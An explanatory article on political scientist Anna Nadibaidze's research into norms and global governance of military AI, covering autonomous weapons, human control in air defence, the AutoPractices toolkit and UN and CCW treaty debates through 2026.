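# Anna Nadibaidze on global governance and norms for military AI

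## Who is Anna Nadibaidze, and what rules for military AI are in dispute?

Anna Nadibaidze is a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and how states try to regulate that use. She and her co-authors argue that the ways armed forces design, train with and operate weapons are already setting the standard for how much control people keep over the use of force. They want binding international rules, and they think a willing group of states could write them without China, Russia or the United States. Speaking for herself in 2025, Nadibaidze called the chance of a new binding instrument slim unless a restricted group of states adopts one.

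The fullest statement of this position is *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (2023), by Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze (the corresponding author), Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Tom Watts. It compares what China, Russia and the United States build with what they argue for at the United Nations. Nadibaidze also gave her own views in an interview with Branka Marijan, published as a *Q&A* by the Canadian disarmament organisation Project Ploughshares in summer 2025. The emphasis differs slightly between the two. The article argues that global regulation is possible, while in the interview Nadibaidze expected voluntary standards and declarations to be the more realistic prospect in the short term.

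### Her work

Nadibaidze studied at McGill University and the London School of Economics. She came to military AI in March 2021, when she joined AutoNorms, a research project at the Center for War Studies. The political scientist Ingvild Bode led the project from August 2020 to July 2025, and the European Research Council funded it. AutoNorms studied how norms, meaning shared standards of appropriate conduct, change through what people do with weapons. The team looked at the United States, China, Japan and Russia, according to the Center for War Studies' *AutoNorms* (2023).

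Nadibaidze worked on Russia. Her doctoral project, which ran until February 2024, took a constructivist approach to why states pursue AI, explaining foreign policy partly by how a state sees itself and wants others to see it. She also followed the UN debate on autonomous weapons. An early result was a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) compared Moscow's plans with its capabilities and covered the Russian debate on autonomous weapons. She has therefore spent years studying the government most firmly opposed to a treaty, which is relevant context for her views on whether one is likely.

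Two further projects, both led by Bode, grew out of AutoNorms. AutoPractices ran from June 2024 to December 2025. Its aim, according to the Center for War Studies' *AutoPractices* (2024), was to produce a toolkit of good practices with the people who design military AI, train personnel for it and use it. HuMach, which the Independent Research Fund Denmark funds until July 2028, studies "distributed agency", the idea that a decision to use force can emerge from people and machines together rather than from either alone. Bode and Nadibaidze sketched the idea in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The people involved in such a decision include the programmers who set an algorithm's parameters and the workers who label its training data, long before any soldier uses the system.

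Nadibaidze has been a postdoctoral researcher in HuMach since August 2025, according to the Center for War Studies' *Anna Nadibaidze*. From September to November 2026 she was also a visiting scholar in Waterloo, Canada, where she worked on a framework for assessing the risks of AI in military targeting, according to the Balsillie School's *Anna Nadibaidze*. During that stay she published an article on Russia's prospects for technological independence in military AI and discussed the subject on a podcast from the Russian exile news outlet Meduza (*Forget ‘The Terminator’*, 2026).

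Her interests have changed over these five years. In the 2025 interview, she counted herself among the researchers who now care more about how people work with AI in war than about "killer robots" that replace people.

### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, and Bode and colleagues adopt it. The ICRC explained how these weapons work in an August 2021 statement to governments, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors compare the surroundings with a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, and the weapon strikes when something fits. The person who activated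 it does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

A target profile can be as crude as a weight, a sound or a radar signature. Bode and colleagues point out that designers face a trade-off, because a broader profile misses fewer intended targets but also matches more things that nobody meant to hit. Whoever decides how broad to make the profile is making a value judgement, usually out of public view.

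A weapon can meet the definition without AI. Israel's Harpy, designed in the 1980s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives onto it. It looks for air-defence radar emissions and can wait for up to nine hours. The journalist James Vincent noted in a 2021 article, which Rešlová also reprints, that even a landmine qualifies on a loose reading of the definition. The AutoNorms team counted more than 130 systems already in use that can track targets autonomously, although tracking a target does not amount to deciding to attack it. AI adds the ability to recognise objects in camera images, which widens the range of possible targets and possible mistakes. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Vincent that a child in the street will not be carrying a powerful radar, but that image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

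Decision-support systems, the other technology at issue, are programs that analyse data to inform a military decision that a human formally takes, for instance by finding patterns in surveillance data or recommending a course of action. The podcast with Meduza covered Russia's Svod, Ukraine's Delta and the American Maven. These systems differ from autonomous weapons in that a person makes the decision, but the difference can be small in practice. In AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, a paper for the UN, Nadibaidze and her colleagues warned that an officer under time pressure may trust the output too much and approve it as a formality, which in effect gives the software an autonomous role.

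Much of the dispute is about human control, meaning people's ability to understand, direct and stop a system's use of force. Military writers distinguish an operator "in the loop", who must choose or approve a target, from one "on the loop", who supervises and can veto. Neither label guarantees much control, because the operator may have only seconds to veto. Bode and colleagues use a stricter test from human factors research, which requires operators to understand how the system reaches its results, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question what the machine proposes. Governments broadly agree that some human control is necessary but not on how much, and adjectives such as "meaningful" and "appropriate" obscure this disagreement.

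In its later writing, the AutoNorms team more often uses the term "human agency", which covers the capacity to understand a system and foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that keeps someone responsible. The term suits decision-support systems better because problems with them may begin long before anyone fires a weapon.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to all these systems. It requires fighters to distinguish civilians from military targets, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. People have to make these judgements, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike will struggle to make them. If an attack goes wrong after an officer followed a program's recommendation, a court would have to work out what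 the officer personally decided.

### The Libyan case

A UN report published just as Nadibaidze began her doctorate contained what became the debate's best-known example. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, described how forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli had driven back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. It reported that uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, steered either by an operator or by machine vision. The panel added that the autonomous systems could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

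Many news outlets took this passage to describe the first battlefield use of killer robots, but the panel did not write in it that a drone acting without supervision had killed anyone. The panel's "or" leaves open which weapon hit which target, and the sentence about connectivity describes how the drones had been programmed, not what they did in a given strike. Haftar's troops suffered heavy casualties, but howitzers and rockets were also in use in the same fighting.

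Bode and colleagues open their article with this case and say that fully autonomous use there is difficult to verify. They contrast the panel's account with a denial from the head of STM, the manufacturer, who said that the Kargu-2 used autonomy mainly for navigation and could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". His denial settles little, because STM's own marketing promised machine-learning algorithms that could deal with vehicles and persons. A more basic obstacle to verification is that autonomy is a matter of programming, as Kallenborn observed, and a Kargu-2 looks the same from the ground whichever mode it is in.

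*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also raises a problem of definition. If the drones only locked onto a target and followed it, they resembled a heat-seeking missile, which few people would call an autonomous weapon, but if they could search for targets and tell them apart, they would meet most definitions. The dispute might therefore have continued even if all the facts about the strike were known, and a treaty that depended on the word "autonomous" would have the same problem.

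A more recent strike left better evidence than outside observers had in Libya. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukraine has documented these as the first civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had picked the final target. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that they had found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage, with its object-recognition code unencrypted and still readable. But the investigators belong to one side of the war, and they too would have had to guess if the computer had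 been encrypted or burnt out. Nadibaidze discussed the strike with Meduza in November 2026 and argued that the "killer robot" framing misses what matters about it.

### Binding and non-binding rules

A binding rule is one that a state has a legal duty to obey, normally because it has ratified a treaty such as the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. If a party breaks such a rule, other parties can hold it responsible under international law. A treaty does not bind states that never joined it. Non-binding rules include political declarations, codes of conduct and guides to best practice. A government that ignores one may face political consequences, but it has not broken the law. Because voluntary texts create no legal duty, they are easier to agree on and can attract governments that would refuse a treaty.

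Binding rules could prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, as the ICRC proposes in its two-tier approach. The prohibitions would cover weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Regulations would limit the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack, how long and over what area they may operate, and their use near civilians, and would require that humans be able to supervise them and switch them off. Binding rules might still be imprecise, and Bode and colleagues concede that principles of this kind would leave governments leeway in how they apply them nationally.

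Humanitarian law already binds everyone, so the dispute is over whether to add to it. The ICRC wants new law partly to clarify how the existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. Russia considers the existing rules sufficient. The AutoNorms team also differs from much of the diplomatic debate on what new rules should cover. A treaty on autonomous weapons would govern the last step of an attack, but decision-support systems shape the many steps before it. A state could comply fully with the treaty while its officers quickly approved machine-made target lists.

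### Where states discuss the rules

The oldest venue is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and since 2017 through a Group of Governmental Experts whose mandate they set. They decide by consensus, so a single determined objector can block a proposal. The group's reports and principles are not legally binding, but a new protocol to the convention would bind the states that accept it.

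Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, but it can also start treaty negotiations and adopt the resulting treaty by a two-thirds majority. The treaty then binds the states that ratify it. The Assembly can address a wider range of issues than the Geneva group. In December 2024, it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI outside autonomous weapons, and the AutoNorms team was responding to that request.

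REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend, and Nadibaidze went to the first two. Each government chooses whether to endorse each summit's closing document, which has no legal force.

The United States led the drafting of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and launched it at the Hague summit in February 2023. Only states can endorse it, and each does so individually. Endorsing it is a political commitment that creates no legal obligation.

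## How can the use of weapons create norms that no state has negotiated?

Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing how much human control over force is enough. Meanwhile, armed forces have had to decide for themselves whenever they set a weapon's parameters or trained a crew to use it. Nadibaidze and her co-authors argue that these everyday decisions create a norm, and that the emerging norm accepts a weaker form of human control. If they are right, leaving the matter unregulated is not neutral, because a standard forms anyway.

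The idea that the use of weapons can create norms comes from Bode and Huelss's *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), which predates Nadibaidze's work on the subject. In 2023, Nadibaidze, Bode, Huelss and two colleagues based their case for new law on it.

### Norms from debate and norms from practice

Scholars of international relations had mostly studied norms that people argue over in public. In their account, campaigners and diplomats persuade governments that a weapon is abhorrent, governments prohibit it, and the stigma grows. Nuclear and chemical weapons are the usual examples. Bode and Huelss objected that this account starts too late, because armies had used both kinds of weapon before the prohibitions. Some idea of their proper use must already have formed in practice, and the research paid little attention to how.

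Bode and Huelss's account depends on a broad definition of a norm, because conduct can be appropriate in more than one sense. Their fundamental norms concern what is morally or legally right, such as respect for human rights, while procedural norms concern what works inside an organisation, such as efficiency, obedience to orders or keeping one's own soldiers alive. Earlier theory treated procedures as the way people carry out principles that others have already settled. Bode and Huelss think that procedures also shape principles. A principle such as human control is too general for an officer to act on, so a procedure has to supply the detail, and after enough repetition people may take the procedure to be what the principle means.

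A 2012 Pentagon directive, for example, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate, so an engineer can't tell from it whether ten seconds is enough. Later engineers would learn what counts as appropriate from the first weapons to pass review under such a rule. Because such design choices look technical, outsiders seldom contest them, and Bode and Huelss suspect that this makes the choices more powerful.

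Customary international law also grows out of what states do, but a custom becomes law only when the practice is widespread and states believe that the law requires or allows it. So few countries field the most advanced weapons that neither condition is close to being met. Bode and Huelss therefore make a weaker claim, that practice creates expectations which make later objections harder. Their example is the American drone programme. Its legality remained in dispute, yet in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and targets deemed a threat, and other governments could cite the programme as a precedent. The poll shows public acceptance but not that the strikes produced it, since voters who feared terrorism might have approved of them from the start.

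### From a design choice to an expectation

The process begins with designers, who decide how broad a target profile should be and choose the data from which a targeting algorithm learns. Bode and colleagues warn that these data may be wrong or unrepresentative. Designers also make assumptions, often unstated, about how far the operator will trust the output, how much the screen should show, and whether the weapon waits for approval or proceeds unless someone stops it.

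Operators then learn to work with the system they receive. If the screen shows a label and a countdown, their training will consist of responding to those. An operator may be free to disagree with the system but have no practical way to check whether it is wrong.

Repeated use turns a practice into a norm as crews operate the system for years, commanders plan around its speed, and buyers expect the next model to be at least as fast. Bode and Huelss describe this as a shift from a "logic of consequences", in which people do something because it is useful, to a "logic of appropriateness", in which they do it because it seems right. Rivalry speeds up the shift, since an armed force that sees an adversary gain an advantage will feel pressure to copy it. The human role can shrink without anyone deciding that less human control is better, because a remote operator slows the weapon down, an enemy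 can jam the link between operator and weapon, and software can sort more data than a person can.

The last step is the most open to doubt. Designers of many technologies make value judgements, and users work within them. But the claim that repetition makes soldiers and officials regard the result as *proper* is about what people believe, and it needs separate evidence.

### An operator with seconds to veto a strike

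Most of the evidence comes from air defence, where crews have worked with automation for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined well-known failures. Such systems matter because they are common. Bode and Watts cite an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate them. In Bode's summary, decades of developing, testing and using these systems had gradually diminished meaningful human control in specific decisions to use force.

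To see what is lost, suppose a radar detects an object 30 kilometres away, approaching at 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. It will arrive in roughly 43 seconds. The system takes 10 seconds to track the object and classify it as hostile, and it will fire unless the operator vetoes the launch. The interceptor must launch at least 15 seconds before impact, so the operator has about 18 seconds to decide.

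Bode and colleagues take a test with three conditions from human factors research, and this operator struggles with each. The operator may know that the system weighs speed, altitude and identification signals to reach its decisions, but not which of these produced the label this time. Good training or a better display could fix that in advance, but the operator could not work it out in 18 seconds under attack.

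The operator must also understand the situation, for example whether an airliner is due on that route or a friendly aircraft is returning damaged. If the operator's only information about the sky comes from the radar that produced the label, studying the screen more closely will not help. Finally, the operator must be able to question the output, which requires a second source and time to consult it. A telephone call to air traffic control could easily take longer than the whole engagement.

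The default matters as much as the time the operator has. When a system fires unless the operator vetoes the strike, an operator who remains unsure has in effect permitted it. Under a rule that required approval, an unsure operator would hold fire, and the people on the ground would bear the risk that the object was a missile. Whoever chose the default, probably years before the engagement, decided who would bear the risk when the operator was unsure. Bode and Huelss mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming nuclear missiles to be false and did not report it. No retaliation would follow if Petrov did nothing, whereas the air-defence system fires if its operator does nothing.

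Bode and colleagues conclude that automation has made the operator's role minimal but more complex. Operators do less, but have to understand a more complicated machine to do it well. Bode and colleagues describe a diminished capacity for control as "an emerging, if not publicly expressed, norm".

The example shows how a veto can be empty, but real accidents are harder to interpret. Bode and Watts studied high-profile failures, including the downing of an Iran Air airliner in 1988 and a Ukrainian one near Tehran in January 2020. Because they chose cases that had gone wrong, we cannot learn from them how often operators with equally little time stopped a mistaken launch. Not all of the failures suggest excessive trust in machines, either. The US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the Iran Air flight, killing 290 people, and the US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's system had tracked the aircraft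 climbing while crew members reported it descending. The crew misunderstood the situation, but closer attention to the system's data might have saved the passengers.

### Is it a norm or only a habit?

People who share a norm behave alike, think the behaviour is proper, and criticise or excuse those who depart from it. Air-defence crews might have only seconds to act because missiles are fast, even if everyone involved regrets it, so the practice alone would not show that they share a norm. Arguing that practice creates norms risks circularity, because the same conduct could serve as both the source of a norm and the proof that it exists.

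Independent evidence would help show whether people had begun to treat the arrangement as a standard. For example, a procurement document might cite the time an older system allowed for a veto as acceptable, instructors might mark trainees down for hesitating, or a board of inquiry might excuse an officer because following the machine was normal.

Weapons whose users are not short of time provide a harder test. If the diminished human role has become a norm, armed forces should accept hurried or nominal checks even where they have time for careful ones. If they restore careful checks whenever the threat allows, time pressure explains the short veto, and the theory loses its best example. Some loitering munitions, for instance, can wait for hours. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, observes that crews usually operate loitering munitions with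 human approval, although some of these weapons appear able to apply force without it. This is some evidence against a simple spread of the air-defence model, but the approval may itself be a formality. Finding out would require examining what the crews know and how long they take.

Bode and Huelss also reported evidence of military resistance to autonomy. Armed forces are organised around control, and the US military cancelled several autonomous programmes after spending heavily on them. One analyst found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". Bode and Huelss nevertheless expected the advantages of autonomy to outweigh this resistance. That expectation comes from a judgement about military incentives, not from the theory of norms. If practice can create norms either for or against autonomy, almost any outcome will fit the theory. To be testable,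 the theory has to predict which practices will spread, and to whom.

Writers also disagree about whether the emerging standard is a bad one. *When the world's at stake*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes works less well, as in ship self-defence systems that must respond at superhuman speed. Insisting on human control there may distract from other ways of making the system safe. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility when they use autonomous systems to extend their own will. In the earlier example, this could mean that a commander really exercised control by deciding to switch on automatic fire over a certain area for a certain period, and that the 18 seconds mattered much less.

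Both pieces give reasons to question the AutoNorms team's judgement that a brief veto is a loss, although neither is a reply to the team and both arguments are compatible with the view that practice shapes standards. The theory alone cannot justify that judgement, because it explains where a standard came from but not whether it is acceptable. To judge acceptability, Bode and colleagues rely on the human factors research and on humanitarian law.

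### Does air defence tell us about newer AI?

In evidence given to the British Parliament in a personal capacity, Watts argued that weapons with autonomous functions are already widely used and that existing practice holds lessons (Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). The lesson that seems to carry over best is that people supervising a fast machine will struggle to correct it if they receive its conclusions but seldom see its reasons, whether it tracks missiles or recommends buildings to bomb.

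Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Air defence usually deals with objects in the sky that have a measurable speed and course, whereas a system that recognises people or vehicles in camera images may have to work in a crowded street. A model trained on large amounts of data can also be harder to understand than older, rule-based software, so air defence probably understates the problem in these respects. It may overstate the problem of time pressure, because an incoming missile imposes a deadline, while commanders planning a strike often set the tempo themselves and could choose a slower one. Evidence about crews who had no time is therefore a poor guide to what officers will do when they have some, and studies of decision-support systems in use would be more helpful than further analogies.

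### Changing practice directly

Nadibaidze and Bode reasoned that if practice can lower the standard of human control, better practice might raise it, and they tried to turn this theory into advice in a project called AutoPractices. Like the 2025 article *Ensuring the Exercise of Human Agency in AI-Based Military Systems*, which Nadibaidze wrote with Bode, Watts and Qiaochu Zhang, the project is based on the assumption that people need to exercise agency throughout a system's life, not only when someone fires. One participant explained that "at the use stage, it might be too late". This position is closer to Wood's than the dispute over vetoes suggests. Wood took part in AutoPractices, and its final publication cites his article on operational constraints.

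*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), an interim "map of practices" that Nadibaidze prepared with Bode, describes the method. The researchers chose experts in law, technology, politics, military affairs and civil society, and had involved 47 by July 2025. From October 2024 to March 2025, participants could answer eight open questions in an online survey, and some also gave interviews. The researchers coded the answers by subject and discussed a draft at two workshops, one online in May and one in Odense in June.

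The map divides a system's life into nine stages, following a model from the engineering association IEEE. They run from the decisions before development, through research, procurement, testing and training, to political planning, command, tactical use and final review. The answers fell into eight themes:

- AI should not replace human decisions, especially on the use of force.
- People must be able to intervene.
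- Users and developers should exchange feedback.
- Everyone involved needs training, including political leaders.
- Policymakers must keep asking whether a system suits its purpose.
- Testing should continue throughout the system's life.
- Records should show which people are responsible.
- Risk assessments should fit the context of use.

These themes are so broad that few people would reject them, but the workshops dealt with harder choices. In one exercise, participants had to design a swarm of underwater drones that reports to a human operator. The swarm could select the most important data and send it at once, which gives the operator a timely picture that the machine has already filtered, or it could send everything, which gives a full picture that may arrive too late. Participants also had to decide whether an operator could tell the swarm on the spot to stop asking about a harmless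 object, or whether that change had to go through testing first. Letting the operator decide looks like more human control, but the swarm will then consult people less often.

Nadibaidze and Bode prepared the finished toolkit, the Center for War Studies' *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), with contributions from 49 participants. It contains 54 sets of practices, many of them directly relevant to the operator with 18 seconds. Before development begins, officials should decide where and against what the system may operate, and require more human intervention where the risk is higher. An air force could apply this by forbidding automatic fire near civilian flight routes. Designers should build screens that show which data points led to a target and offer several courses of action. Independent testers should check whether users understand the system, without relying on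 the manufacturer's claims, and should be able to recommend against deploying it. Crews should practise cross-checking the system's output.

For use in the field, the toolkit recommends ways to slow a system down, override it or switch it off, and suggests having several operators review a targeting decision. It also proposes recorders like the "black boxes" in aircraft. Little of this can help once a missile is on its way. The map exempts fast-moving incoming threats from its speed limits, even though the theory's main evidence comes from that situation. For air defence, the useful recommendations are therefore mostly those that apply before a threat is detected.

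The method can establish what a varied group of informed people believe would help, but not whether the practices do help, because the team did not observe crews using them or compare crews with and without them. The survey also gave participants a definition of human agency and asked how to ensure it, so we learn little from their agreement that agency matters. Before collecting answers, the team had drawn up a list of expected themes from the literature. Nadibaidze writes that the list did not dictate the analysis, but accountability, testing and training appear both there and among the results. The Center for War Studies reports a consensus without saying how many participants supported each practice, so readers cannot tell a widely held view from one person's suggestion. Researchers could address some of these doubts with a simulation. They could show two groups of operators the same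 mixture of missiles and airliners, give only one group the system's reasons, and count the mistaken launches each group stopped and the real threats it let through.

The toolkit has acknowledged limits. It assumes that the people involved act in good faith, and it does not cover how poorer armed forces would pay for the extra work. The stakeholders drew on the technology available at the time, and future AI agents will probably require changes to some practices. Nadibaidze and Bode expect adoption to be gradual. They describe their approach as a complement to international rules, partly because they think detailed rules on human control "cannot be expected soon".

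Voluntary adoption also faces the competitive pressure that Bode and Huelss described in 2018. Cross-checking takes time, and an armed force that expects its rival to skip it has a reason to skip it too. The toolkit offers no way to hold the rival to the same standard, though a treaty might if the rival joined.

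## Can the United Nations produce binding rules on autonomous weapons?

China, Russia and the United States have each resisted the kind of treaty many other governments want, and any of them can block one in the Geneva talks under the CCW. The UN General Assembly could get round this by voting, but its resolutions from 2023 to 2025 did not open negotiations. The Geneva talks have made more progress than seemed likely in early 2023, when Nadibaidze and her co-authors described them as stalled. The parties agreed on a text in September 2026 and in November gave themselves two years to develop rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

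### Why the Geneva talks stalled

By early 2023, nine years of talks had produced one tangible result, the 11 Guiding Principles of 2019. These affirm, among other things, that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. Supporters of a ban considered these non-binding principles a weak basis for law. Bode and colleagues attributed the lack of progress largely to the conflicting positions of the three largest developers.

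China says that it wants a ban, on the model of the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. But in a 2018 position paper it gave the weapons to be banned five essential features:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention throughout the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

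This definition would exclude a drone with a working off switch, and few armies would want a weapon without one. China could therefore support a ban and keep developing loitering munitions that reportedly find targets on their own. Bode and colleagues attribute China's interest in a ban mainly to fear of the American lead in military technology. They attended the Geneva meetings and saw no clear sense of urgency in the Chinese delegation.

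Russia has opposed any new measures. It considers existing law sufficient and the discussion premature, because autonomous weapons have no agreed definition and are a future technology. Yet its experts have cited experience with existing systems as evidence that autonomy makes weapons more precise. Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". Its procedural demands held up the 2022 meetings, and Bode and colleagues expect it to stay out of any forum where it can't block proposals.

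The United States was more open to the discussion at first. As its rivalry with China and Russia grew, its delegates emphasised the benefits of autonomy more and urged others not to "stigmatize or ban" the technology. They described "appropriate" human judgement as a flexible term and offered the Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of such judgement, although Bode and Watts found that human control was diminished in air defence.

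According to Bode and colleagues, Russia and the United States have used the consensus rule to block binding rules. China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons sets a very high threshold for any rule it would accept.

### The case against new law

Russia's legal argument does not depend on Russia's own conduct. Humanitarian law covers every weapon, so an attack with a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already illegal where civilians are present. The UN General Assembly agreed in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that states must not use a weapon that cannot comply with the law. A special treaty would add little where the law is clear, and negotiators might restrict the wrong things while the technology is still changing. The argument over whether the Kargu-2 counts as autonomous shows how easily that could happen.

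The general rules don't settle how much a commander must know in advance, which weakens this argument. Two governments can accept the duty to spare civilians and still disagree about whether a munition may search for targets over a town for six hours. A treaty could limit the time or area, but the disagreement remains if each state chooses its own form of control.

Bode and colleagues also cite the war in Ukraine. In July 2022, Russian missiles that officials called "high-precision" hit a residential area in Vinnytsia and killed more than 20 civilians. The strike is a good reason to doubt that better technology would make Russian attacks more humane. But it doesn't refute the legal argument, and it weakens the case for a treaty, since a government that breaks existing law may well break a new one.

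The United States argues that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. If a commander has to destroy a gun near a village, unguided shells would scatter, while a munition that recognises the gun and attacks nothing else might kill fewer people. The right amount of human involvement also varies, because a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a crowded street present different problems. The UN General Assembly also acknowledged in its 2025 resolution that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

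The two-tier approach would address much of this argument. It would allow the munition aimed at the gun, within limits, and prohibit only unpredictable weapons and those directed at people. The remaining dispute is partly about evidence. Whether autonomy saves lives depends on what the new weapon replaces and on whether armies with cheap, accurate weapons carry out more strikes, which can't be determined from the accuracy of a single strike.

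### A treaty without the major powers

Bode and colleagues saw two ways around the veto. States could vote in the General Assembly to begin negotiations, a route that led to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the nuclear weapons ban of 2017. Or a group of governments could create its own forum, as Canada did for landmines and Norway and Ireland did for cluster munitions. The researchers thought that states from the Global South might take the lead, since they had played a key role in negotiating the nuclear ban.

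A General Assembly vote for a treaty looks winnable. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules in November 2026, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Abstentions don't count towards the Assembly's two-thirds majority, so if all 100 voted for a treaty, defeating it would take more than 50 votes against. In December 2016, the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban.

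It is less clear that these countries want to leave the Geneva talks. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument within the CCW. A government can want a treaty and still prefer one that the countries with the largest armed forces help to write, even if that takes longer.

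Bode and colleagues suggest that a treaty could be worth having even without those armed forces. They argue that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions had value without early support from the states that possessed those weapons. The nuclear ban came into force in 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Bode and colleagues cite the objection that it puts no pressure on states "convinced of the utility" of nuclear weapons, but reply that a ban works gradually, by stigmatising a weapon and making it morally and politically harder to possess.

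The reply is plausible but hard to test, because its supporters can always say that the stigma needs more time. The landmine treaty, the older and better example, has also weakened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it, citing the threat from Russia, even though the stigma had lasted for more than two decades.

Autonomous weapons may be even harder to stigmatise. Campaigners can identify a landmine and show what it does, but with the Kargu-2 it has already proved hard to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that verification is a different problem for autonomous weapons than for nuclear weapons, but they don't explain how a treaty would solve it.

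They argue that practice creates norms, and accept that new principles would have to engage with the norms it has already set. If they are right, a treaty faces a further difficulty, because the armed forces that use autonomous weapons most will do most to shape the standard, and these are the ones likely to stay outside. Members could set a competing example, particularly if they included arms exporters or allies whose soldiers serve alongside American ones. The treaty would probably restrain its members well before it changed Russian or American conduct. That might still justify it, but it is a smaller benefit than global regulation.

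### What the General Assembly has voted for

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023. In it, the Assembly stressed an urgent need to address the concerns these weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the resolution by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists 152 votes in favour in the full Assembly.

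Resolution 79/62 followed on 2 December 2024 with 166 votes in favour. It provided for talks in New York in 2025, the first open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and 15 states abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The abstainers included China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine, as well as four of the five countries that soon announced they would leave the landmine treaty. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

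The third resolution, 80/57, passed on 1 December 2025. The UN General Assembly recorded 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions. The Assembly called on the CCW's members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". It noted the Secretary-General's appeal for a binding two-tier treaty but did not endorse it. In 2026, 163 states backed that year's resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

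These majorities are much larger than the group of about 100 governments that want binding rules, so dozens must have voted for more discussion without committing to a treaty. Resolution 80/57 also sent the matter back to Geneva, where the veto applies. The votes suggest that the Assembly could act if its members wished, but they don't show that a majority wants to use it to bypass the CCW.

A separate series of resolutions on military AI more broadly began in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which requested views and received a response from the AutoNorms team. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a successor by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It mainly added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, as the Netherlands explained in a UN meeting. The committee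 approved another resolution, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, by only 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Support seems to fall when a resolution concerns a specific military capability, and a vote to begin treaty negotiations would face the same difficulty.

### The experts' text of September 2026

In 2023, the CCW's members asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the group could draft the contents of a treaty without deciding whether there would be one. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", which he revised as governments commented.

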